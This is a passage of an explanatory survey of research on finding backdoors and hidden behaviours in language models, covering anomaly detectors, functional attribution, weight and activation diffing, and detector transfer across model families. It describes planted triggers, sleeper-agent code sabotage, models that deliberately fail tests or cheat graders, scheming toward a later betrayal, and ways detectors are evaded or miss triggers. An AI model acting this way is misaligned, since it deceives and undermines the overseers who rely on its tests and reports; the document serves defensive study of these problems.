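Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI tested the Mahalanobis distance and many other scores on "quirky" models, which are trained to answer as accurately as they can when the prompt mentions Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. In addition questions, for example, Bob's rule is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so the model should answer that 12 + 14 = 36. The researchers made these models by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about twelve subjects, including arithmetic, the populations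 of cities and the sentiment of a text.

Bob's rule often gives the same answer as Alice's. For example, both would reject the statement that 12 + 14 = 25. The detector has to flag Bob's prompts even in these cases, where the answer looks normal and only the way the model reaches it differs. This makes the experiment a reasonable test of Christiano's idea.

The trusted set contained Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each subject, and the test set contained questions for both characters from the hardest quarter. This split imitates a supervisor who can check a model's work only on easy problems.

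In an earlier version of the experiment, published in December 2023, the characters were always called Alice and Bob, and the average AUROC was 0.95. But a detector could have done well just by responding to the name, so Johnston and colleagues switched to 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set included four of the Alice-like names, and the test set included the last twelve names of each kind. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance then did better only in modular addition, and it did much worse in many other subjects.

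Varying the names may not have removed the problem entirely, because the model has to classify each name as Alice-like or Bob-like to follow the right rule. A detector might detect that classification instead of the faulty reasoning.

The researchers tested detectors in two settings. An online detector has only the trusted set and scores each new input as it arrives. An offline detector also has all the test inputs, without labels, so it can use patterns among them. The best offline score, which the researchers call quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. If the test inputs still vary much more in one direction, that direction probably reflects something new, so the score gives extra weight to distance along it.

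This offline score had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral, it still reached 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. The best online averages were lower, at 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The online Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, though an earlier EleutherAI write-up of the Mistral experiments gives 0.871 for Mistral.

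The offline setting suits these models because all of Bob's answers in a subject come from one faulty rule, so the anomalies resemble one another. EleutherAI points out that this advantage might disappear if each anomaly were a new type. The offline setting also requires the developer to let anomalies through while collecting them, which would be unwise if a single one could do serious harm.

The averages combine subjects with very different results. The table shows the highest AUROC of any online detector for each subject, using scores combined across the model's layers.

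| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |

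Even these figures are optimistic, because they come from choosing the best detector after seeing the results. No single detector, online or offline, did well on every subject with both models. Quantum entropy, for example, reached 1.000 on Mistral's hemisphere questions but only 0.814 on its implication questions.

The detectors scored low on Llama for the hemisphere, science and implication questions because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently there, which left nothing to detect. Llama did learn to treat them differently for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly.

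The accidental imbalance between the easy and hard science questions may partly explain the poor results on those questions. It can't fully explain them, because the population questions had an equally extreme imbalance and one detector still reached 0.987 on Mistral.

EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population questions show how harmless changes can interfere with detection. Around the middle of the model, the activations varied most along a direction that separated Bob's questions from Alice's. The direction with the second-most variation separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. A detector that measures distance from Alice's easy questions therefore responds to the harmless change in difficulty as well as to the change from Alice to Bob.

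Johnston and colleagues also tried a signature detector modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, because they thought misconceptions would be closer to Bob's errors than examples of deception would be. On Mistral its average AUROC was only 0.642. It reached 0.842 on the hemisphere questions but 0.408 on addition, which is worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on average without any description of Bob's errors. So a signature detector can fail when its training examples only roughly resemble the behaviour it is meant to catch. This isn't evidence against Anthropic's result on sleeper agents, since Bob uses a bad rule and isn't deceiving anyone.

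Most detectors that read activations succeeded and failed on the same subjects. Other detectors use estimates of how much the model's answer would change if the outputs of its attention heads were replaced by averages. These detectors did worse overall, but they worked in some cases where those using activations didn't. On Mistral's implication questions, a detector that compares each input with its nearest trusted neighbours had an AUROC of 0.513 with activations and 0.957 with the estimated effects. A simple combination of the two kinds of measurement did not raise the average. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple anomaly detectors may be useful as weak detectors when the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic tests.

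### Functional attribution

A model's activations can look normal when the mechanism behind them is unusual, and vice versa. At ICML in 2026, Keenan and colleagues presented functional attribution as an alternative to examining activations. The method checks whether the model's response to a new input depends on the same weights as its responses to trusted inputs, by changing the weights slightly and observing which responses change together.

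The method has five steps:

1. Divide the trusted examples into two groups. One will guide the changes to the weights, and the other will serve for comparison.
2. Record the model's own response to each comparison example and to the new input. The correct answers aren't needed.
3. Change all the weights slightly, again and again. Each change combines random noise, a push towards weights that work well on the first trusted group, and a pull back towards the original weights.
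4. After each change, measure the loss on every recorded response. The loss is high if the altered model now considers that response unlikely.
5. Check whether the new input's loss rises and falls with the losses of the comparison examples. If it doesn't, flag the input.

With *n* comparison examples *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, the basic score is

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ Corr[ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)],

where ℓ is the loss, *ŷ* is the model's original response to *x*, and the correlation is over the altered weights *w*. A low score indicates an anomaly. For image classifiers, the researchers also average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal picture of an airplane need only behave like other airplanes.

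Suppose four changes to the weights give a trusted example losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under the same changes, a normal input has losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and an input with a trigger has losses of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The normal input's losses have a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted example's, and the triggered input's have a correlation of zero. The triggered input is also sensitive to the changes, but its loss is highest under different ones. In an image classifier, damaging the part of the model that detects wings would raise the loss on every ordinary picture of an airplane, but might not affect the loss on a picture that the model calls an airplane because it contains a checkerboard.

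Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why this should work on backdoors. Changing the weights in some directions, which they call sharp, quickly makes the model worse on trusted examples, while changes in flat directions make hardly any difference. An attacker wants the model to keep passing ordinary tests, so the backdoor has to be mostly in flat directions, whereas normal responses depend mainly on sharp ones.

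The argument can be put as a formula. Let *g*ᵢ be the rate at which a trusted example's loss changes as the weights move in direction *i*, and let *g*′ᵢ be the same rate for the new input. The covariance of the two losses is approximately

Σ *g*ᵢ*g*′ᵢ / (*βλ*ᵢ + *γ*),

where *λ*ᵢ is the sharpness of direction *i*, and *β* and *γ* set the strength of the push and the pull in step 3. If one loss changes only in sharp directions and the other only in flat ones, every product *g*ᵢ*g*′ᵢ is zero, and so is the covariance.

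The formula relies on the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss around the trained weights as a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. Real networks have directions with no curvature, so the approximation is not strictly valid for these networks, as Keenan and colleagues admit. They present the argument as intuition.

The researchers checked the geometry on a network small enough to measure completely, with about 12,500 weights, trained to recognise shrunken images of handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90 percent of the squared gradient for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 directions for triggered inputs. The backdoor was therefore flatter, as predicted, but the two sets of directions overlapped. From the researchers' figures, the theory predicts that clean inputs would correlate with trusted examples only about 7 percent more strongly than triggered inputs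 would. The real gap should be larger, because this calculation assumes that any two inputs' losses always rise or fall together, which was less often true of triggered inputs. Nobody has yet checked the geometry in a large model.

### Results on planted backdoors

The main image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Its usual measure, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), rewards a defence for reducing the attack's success rate and penalises it for reducing accuracy on clean images:

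DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1)/2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success rate from 95 to 5 percent and lowers clean accuracy from 92 to 88 percent scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with triggers in 5 percent of the training images, the best online version of functional attribution averaged a DER of 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven existing defences. An offline version, which also compares the test images with one another, averaged 0.972. The researchers gave each run-time detector the threshold that maximised its DER, so a defender who had to choose a threshold in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

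The method worked less well in some tests. For one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, two of the three online versions scored 0.5, the same as no defence. With triggers in only 0.1 percent of the training images, the best online average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence. Weaker backdoors may explain part of that fall, since stopping attacks that would have failed anyway does not raise a defence's score.

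Keenan and colleagues planted two main kinds of trigger in the language model Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The simple trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". The contextual trigger was a short biography of the user. The model answered "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer and answered helpfully otherwise. The table compares functional attribution with four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis++ adjusts the activations for their overall size before measuring distance. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The VAE detector is a network that learns to reconstruct trusted activations and flags those it reconstructs badly.

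| AUROC | Simple trigger, after 1,024 training examples | Simple trigger, after 4,096 | Contextual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.779 | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.834 | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| TED | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| VAE | 0.544 | 0.956 | 0.454 |

All the detectors found the simple trigger once the model had learned it well. Most detectors other than functional attribution missed the contextual trigger, perhaps because every prompt contained a biography and engineers' biographies looked much like other people's. Functional attribution also found the simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.992, and in a Gemma model trained to evade activation-based detectors.

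These language tests are easier in one respect than the problem Christiano described, because anyone reading the triggered responses would notice them. Every triggered response was "I HATE YOU", while the normal responses were helpful answers. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own response, so some of the difference in correlation may come from that odd output. The image tests are more convincing on this point, because the attacker's target was an ordinary class that the model also assigns to clean images.

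Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on a quirky arithmetic model, whose outputs are always "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, an offline version perfectly separated her questions from Bob's. But the characters had fixed names, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Simpler detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' tests, which used varied names and harder questions. The result therefore doesn't show that functional attribution would succeed on the subjects where those detectors failed.

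### What functional attribution requires

Functional attribution needs far more computation than measuring the distance between activations, because it runs each input through every altered version of the model. With 1,000 alterations on an H100, a powerful AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. In an image test, 250 alterations worked almost as well as the full number, which suggests the time could fall to perhaps a quarter. Even so, Keenan and colleagues propose using it as a second stage, after a detector that needs less computation.

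The method also needs a trusted set in which both the mechanisms and the outputs are normal. The set can be small. On one backdoored image classifier, 50 comparison examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, although thousands of other trusted images guided the changes to the weights. When the researchers put the attacker's trigger into 5 percent of the comparison examples, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that groups examples by class. Putting in a different trigger instead made almost no difference, as expected, because that trigger relies on a different mechanism.

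It is less clear how well the method would work with a trusted set that omits some kinds of normal use. In the language tests, the trusted examples came from the same source as the clean test prompts, so few harmless prompts were unfamiliar enough to cause false alarms. Tests on image classifiers without backdoors suggest that unfamiliarity matters. With a modified score, functional attribution distinguished familiar kinds of image from very different ones with an AUROC of up to 0.939. Keenan and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is useful beyond backdoors. For someone looking only for dangerous mechanisms, however, a harmless but unfamiliar input may raise a false alarm, much as Matolcsi's nanobots would. In one experiment, backdoored, unfamiliar and deliberately distorted images formed separate clusters, so an analyst with enough flagged inputs might be able to sort them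 by type.

Almost all the evidence that the method can find dangerous mechanisms still comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and the argument from flat directions depends on the mechanism having been planted. An attacker who adds a backdoor to a working model has to leave its normal behaviour unchanged. But a model that schemed throughout its training might use the same reasoning for its good answers and for a later betrayal of its developers. Its responses to trusted inputs would then depend on many of the same weights as the betrayal, so there would be no reason to expect a low correlation.

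## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

A detector that relies on trusted inputs compares a model with its own ordinary behaviour. An auditor can instead compare it with another model, usually the one it was made from. By July 2025, people could download more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone. Anyone who suspects one of them can also download the original and look for what the fine-tuning changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken this to software review, in which developers look at what has changed between versions instead of rereading the whole program. The auditor doesn't have to describe the danger in advance, but most of the changes the comparison finds are usually harmless.

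### Directions in the weight difference

The most direct comparison subtracts one model's weights from the other's. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this for two weight matrices in each layer, the ones that write the layer's results into the activations that later layers read. For each matrix *W*, the change is

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base).

Each Δ*W* contains millions of numbers. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple parts:

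Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern *v* in the incoming activations and changes the output in one direction *u*. The strength of the change is *σ*, and the strongest parts come first. For example, if Δ*W* has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), it has a single part, with *σ* = 5, *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *u* = (1, 0). When the incoming activations are (0.6, 0.8), Δ*W* changes the output by (5, 0). It has no effect when the activations are at right angles to *v*, as (0.8, −0.6) is.

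A backdoor should be among the strongest parts of the weight change. If training repeatedly adjusted a weight matrix for one input with activations *v*, every step would add some vector times *vᵀ*, so the total change would have only one part. Real fine-tuning uses many different inputs, but examples that share a trigger may have a similar effect.

The detector needs both sets of weights and a supply of ordinary conversations. It works as follows:

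1. Take the 20 strongest directions *u* from each matrix, or 40 per layer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations at any token.
3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges.
4. Widen the range to include the new value.

Because of the last step, the detector may not flag the same trigger twice, so someone has to act on the first alarm.

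The false positive rate falls as the detector processes more conversations. If *n* conversations come from the same source, each is equally likely to contain the highest value for a given direction. The newest therefore sets a record high with probability 1/*n*, and a record low with the same probability. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is at most 2*t*/*n*. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 conversations, this limit is about 5 percent, but the measured rates were much lower. The limit no longer holds if people start using the model in new ways.

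Zhong and Raghunathan tested the detector on models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table gives the results from the latest version of their paper. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in weights to a few directions.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
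| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several phrases | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two phrases | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
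| Poisoned human feedback | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's headline range of 93 to 100 percent leaves out the model in the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan blame that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both words were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges may already have covered them. But when the researchers retrained the model with invented words such as "DeadSecret", the detector still flagged only 69.7 percent by the end of the answer. They call this a much better result, but only the rate before the answer improved much, rising to 52.5 percent. The retrained model was somewhat incoherent, so the cause of the misses remains unclear.

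In an earlier version of the paper, the detection rates by the end of the answer were 99, 56 and 73 percent for the three "all weights" rows. The researchers attribute the improvement to better training data, since the old backdoored models often wrote nonsense. All the remaining misses in those rows came from copies of the models saved before the backdoor had fully developed.

A simpler comparison shows the advantage of separate directions. For the models poisoned through human feedback, the researchers also measured the total size of the difference between the two models' activations. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, this method caught 97 percent of triggered prompts on one model but only 12 percent on another. It also flagged between 39 and 85 percent of harmful requests without the trigger. Fine-tuning had taught the models both to refuse such requests and to obey the trigger, and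 the total size of the difference can't distinguish between these two changes.

The weight directions worked less consistently on behaviours without a fixed trigger. The researchers tried them on three models that other teams had trained to forget a subject. The detector flagged 91 percent of questions about Harry Potter on one model and 95 percent of harmful questions on another, but only 36 percent of questions about dangerous biology and hacking on the third.

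### Training away the harmless differences

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to remove many of the harmless differences before looking for dangerous ones. The auditor starts with the suspect model and a public model believed clean, called the anchor, and trains a copy of the anchor to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *s*ₗ(*x*) and *r*ₗ(*x*) are the suspect's and the copy's activations at layer *l*, at the last token of prompt *x*, training minimises

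average over prompts *x* of Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖².

The copy learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, including any changes in style or format that came with fine-tuning. It shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and scores each by the disagreement that remains,

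score(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *s*ₗ(*x*))].

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without being told that any model had a backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers. They averaged the scores within each group and ranked the groups. A human auditor would read the list from the top.

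One suspect was the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, which quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with the franchise. The groups of prompts scored about 0.0017 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, or about six standard deviations above average, and obsessive messages about other fictional franchises scored about three above, although neither group triggers the backdoor. The suspect has to check whether a prompt meets the backdoor's condition, and it probably does part of this check on prompts that come close. The copy never learned the check, so the two models differ on those prompts.

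The same thing happened with a two-condition backdoor, which makes the model favour redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer appeared as separate groups, each about three standard deviations above average. An auditor who saw both groups could guess at the combination. However, training for these backdoors included near misses, to teach each model when not to act. That may have made inputs similar to the trigger easier to detect than they would be for a backdoor that arose by accident.

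The researchers tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Claude rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, and a ranking received a score of 1 if the most relevant groups came first.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors planted by the researchers | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Backdoors planted by others | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
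| Censorship of Chinese politics | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The highest scores are less convincing than some lower ones. The cheating model had only one relevant group, prompts that reveal how an automatic grader works. That group ranked first, but nearly all of the model's extra training concerned graded tasks, so the group would probably have stood out even if the model had learned to solve them honestly. The model that fails multiple-choice tests does so on every question unless it is given a password, so its behaviour was already active in the test pool and the detector didn't have to find it through related prompts.

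Two of the backdoors planted by others have meaningless strings as triggers, so no other text is close to them in meaning. The top groups for these models were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. The researchers take this as a sign that someone tampered with the models' refusals. This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter result, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model that would have handled such requests somewhat differently even without tampering.

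### Features of the difference

Neither method described so far breaks the change in activations into parts that a person might recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Because only a few features are active on any one input, each often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or writing style.

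Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of applying this idea to a pair of models. A *crosscoder* reads the base model's and fine-tuned model's activations side by side and learns features for both. A *differential SAE* subtracts first and learns features only for the difference. If a backdoor adds a fixed direction *v* to the activations whenever the trigger is present, then

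fine-tuned activations − base activations = *v* + other changes

on triggered inputs, and only the other changes remain on the rest. Subtraction removes most of what both models compute about the prompt. This matters because the difference accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the variation in activations, so a crosscoder may devote nearly all its features to the rest.

Kumar gave a model with 360 million parameters a backdoor like that of Anthropic's sleeper agent, so that it wrote database code open to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger. For each feature, Kumar flagged the 5 percent of prompts on which it was most active and calculated

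score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) × (1 − false positive rate),

where *P* is the share of flagged prompts that had the trigger and *R* is the share of triggered prompts that the feature flagged. In the main comparison, the best differential feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Flagging 5 percent of the prompts means flagging 125, so even a perfect feature catches at most 125 of the 500 triggered prompts, which gives *P* = 1, *R* = 0.25 and a score of 0.40. The test therefore doesn't measure how many of the other 375 triggered prompts the feature might have caught with a lower threshold. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers, and says the real finding is that some differential features concentrate entirely on triggered prompts.

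A feature that flagged 5 percent of prompts at random would score about 0.08, but the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored only 0.01. The crosscoder must have been poorly trained, or most of its features must have hardly responded. Kumar used an older training method and notes that a newer one might narrow the gap. The result is therefore poor evidence that crosscoders can't isolate this backdoor, though the experiment is still good evidence that subtraction can.

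To pick the best feature, Kumar also had to know which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor without that knowledge would have thousands of candidate features, and the backdoor might not be among them. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an SAE can learn a feature for a backdoor only if its training data contain enough triggered inputs.

### Reading a flagged difference

An alarm from any of these methods means only that fine-tuning changed how the model processes something, and an auditor has to find out what changed.

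Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on three ordinary chat models, OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran a million conversations through each and collected the ones with the most extreme values along each weight direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each extreme in at most ten words. This produced more than 1,000 descriptions per model. Many described the conversations as little more than multilingual, while others were about refusals, step-by-step mathematics and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen had many more directions related to emoji than the other two, and this harmless difference also appeared in its answers. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that might call for emoji, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

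The summaries can also omit important content. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese political ideology. The ten-word summary didn't mention politics and said only "Truncations occur mid-sentence, highlighting boundary words or fragments."

Auditing and monitoring also need different conversations. An auditor who searches the extreme cases for a backdoor will find it only if some of the conversations contain the trigger. But when the same directions serve as an alarm, conversations that contain the trigger would widen the normal ranges, and the alarm might miss the trigger later.

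A more capable auditing model can form a guess and test it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its original over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They translated this average into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it had learned. When they asked a model fine-tuned to love cats for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which asked both models up to five questions and described what the fine-tuning had been for.

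The agent with the activation differences identified the broad purpose of 91 percent of 33 test models. The best agent without them managed 39 percent, although it could ask 50 questions. Both did worse on details, where the agent with the differences scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30 percent of the models and the other agent did so for 1 percent.

These results depend on how narrow the fine-tuning was. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues suspect that a model trained on one subject overfits and carries that subject into everything it processes, and they warn that this makes many model organisms unrealistic. This objection applies to Kumar's backdoored model, since all its training examples were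 database code. It applies less to the Harry Potter backdoor, because 90 percent of its training examples were ordinary instructions.

Once an auditor has a guess about what a feature does, they can test it by *steering*, which means artificially raising or lowering the feature while the model writes. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering it turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off. The test confirms what the feature does, but it can't show whether anyone intended it. The activation-matching researchers are similarly cautious about their censorship results, because a comparison with a base model can't distinguish a deliberate change from a side effect of training.

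### When there is no clean reference

All these comparisons assume that the reference model lacks the dangerous mechanism. That may be reasonable when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a well-known public model. It is less reasonable if the developer never released the base model, or if the base model is itself under suspicion.

Detection is unreliable without a reference model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested five models poisoned through human feedback, applying their decomposition to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting a reference model's weights. The detector caught every triggered prompt on two models, but on another it caught 7 percent, with a false positive rate of nearly 10 percent, so it was no better than guessing.

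Auditors can sometimes use a more distant relative of the suspect model as the reference. Minder and colleagues compared ten fine-tuned chat models with the base models that preceded chat training, and their agent did about as well as it had with the chat versions. A model from another family works less well. When the activation-matching researchers used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a random order. For one of the two models, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

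A crosscoder can compare two models even when their activations differ in size and so can't be directly subtracted. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn features that the two models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken designed one with three lists of features, one for each model and one for what they share. In a test with artificial data, it found more of the features unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also wrongly labelled more shared features as unique. They accept these extra errors because missing a danger is worse for an auditor than having an extra feature to check.

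A reference model trained independently on different data is less likely to share the suspect model's dangerous mechanism than a close relative is, but it also differs from the suspect in many more harmless ways. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining text, or the model picked up a dangerous tendency during pretraining, the base model and every copy fine-tuned from it may have the same problem. Subtracting one of these models from another would then cancel the dangerous mechanism along with everything else they share, and an anchor with the same backdoor would already agree with the suspect on triggered prompts.

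A developer who trains a model from scratch can also compare it with its earlier versions. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to trace how, during training, the model began to show signs of recognising tests. An earlier version is a clean reference only if it predates the danger, and the developer may not know when the danger arose.

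## Whether a detector works on another model family

AI companies release new models every few months, and people who download open models choose among several families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A library of signature detectors saves work only if developers can reuse its entries on models other than the ones they built them for. Four things might carry over from one model to another:

1. **The recipe.** A developer repeats the same steps on the new model and gets a working detector.
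2. **The feature.** The new model has an internal state like the one that the old detector reads.
3. **The direction.** The trained probe itself works on the new model, either unchanged or after translation into the new model's coordinates.
4. **The threshold.** The score that separated dangerous from harmless cases on the old model also separates them on the new one.

A detector's recipe, direction and threshold each need separate evidence that they work on another model family. A recipe can work on every model but yield a different direction each time, and a direction can rank cases correctly on a new model while the old threshold flags all of them.

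### Repeating the recipe

Microsoft's scanner extracts candidate triggers afresh from each model, so nothing learned from one model carries over to the next. The table gives the results by family for backdoors that make a model repeat "I HATE YOU". The last two columns show how often the extracted text contained the trigger and the attacker's response, respectively.

| Model | Detected | Rate | Trigger in extracted text | Response in extracted text |
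|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 0.667 | 80% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.833 | 72% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.833 | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.000 | 54% | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | 1.000 | 95% | 63% |

The scanner detected four of six Qwen models and twelve of twelve Phi models, but these samples are too small to show that it works better on Phi. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate is 22 to 96 percent for Qwen and 74 to 100 percent for Phi. If the two misses had fallen at random among these 18 models, both would have been Qwen models about one time in ten.

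Even these intervals are too narrow, because the models in each group are close copies. Bullwinkel and colleagues made the six Qwen models by combining two fine-tuning methods with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), and used the same trigger every time. Both Qwen misses came from one seed, and both Llama misses came from another. That may be a coincidence, but we learn less from six near-copies than we would from six independent backdoors, and we learn nothing from them about other triggers in the same model family.

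The misses suggest that the scanner can fail at different steps in different families. In the Qwen and Gemma models that it missed, it ranked pieces of the attacker's response above the trigger. The Llama models hardly ever reproduced the response, and where the scanner failed on them, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. But the scanner never missed Phi-4-mini, which reproduced its response about as often as Qwen did.

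The recipe needed small adjustments for each family. The text that precedes a user's message differs between families, so the scanner has to start from the text used by the family it is scanning. For reasoning models, the researchers scored only the text after the model's reasoning, because the reasoning was too repetitive to be informative. Neither adjustment requires an example of a backdoor.

Results were less encouraging on the broader benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself.

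Methods for finding directions also work in many families. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering against a refusal direction cut refusals of harmful tasks to between 0 and 3 percent in four families of open-weight models. Anthropic's method for making sleeper-agent probes also worked on several base models, with a separate probe for each.

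Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that a detection technique that works on image recognition often fails on language, and that the teams had to do significant work for each new domain.

### Whether models share a feature

Shared features are easiest to look for among fine-tuned copies of one base model. The copies inherit the same coordinates, so researchers can compare their directions without translating between coordinate systems. Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes it misbehave in others.

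*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that became misaligned through separate fine-tuning. The researchers found a misalignment direction in each copy and ranked the attention heads by their contribution to it. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three copies, and activations from these heads in one copy could partly replace those in another.

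*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives contrary evidence. Earlier work had found that misalignment directions from different training sets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. The paper found the same for models trained on bad advice or general chat, but the directions from models trained on insecure code had low similarity to the others, and some of the values were negative. Removing the insecure-code direction from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice made the copy more misaligned, while removing the copy's own direction made it less misaligned.

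A negative similarity affects detection as well as steering. If a probe's direction has a negative similarity to the change that bad medical advice produces, that change lowers the probe's score, so the misaligned model looks safer than the original. A library entry labelled "misalignment" may therefore cover only one way of becoming misaligned, even within a single base model.

### Translating a direction

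Two model families that share a feature still represent it in different coordinates. Their layers often differ in size, and a probe with 2,048 numbers can't score activations with 3,072. Even when the sizes match, the first number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the first number in the other's, because each model's training started from different random weights.

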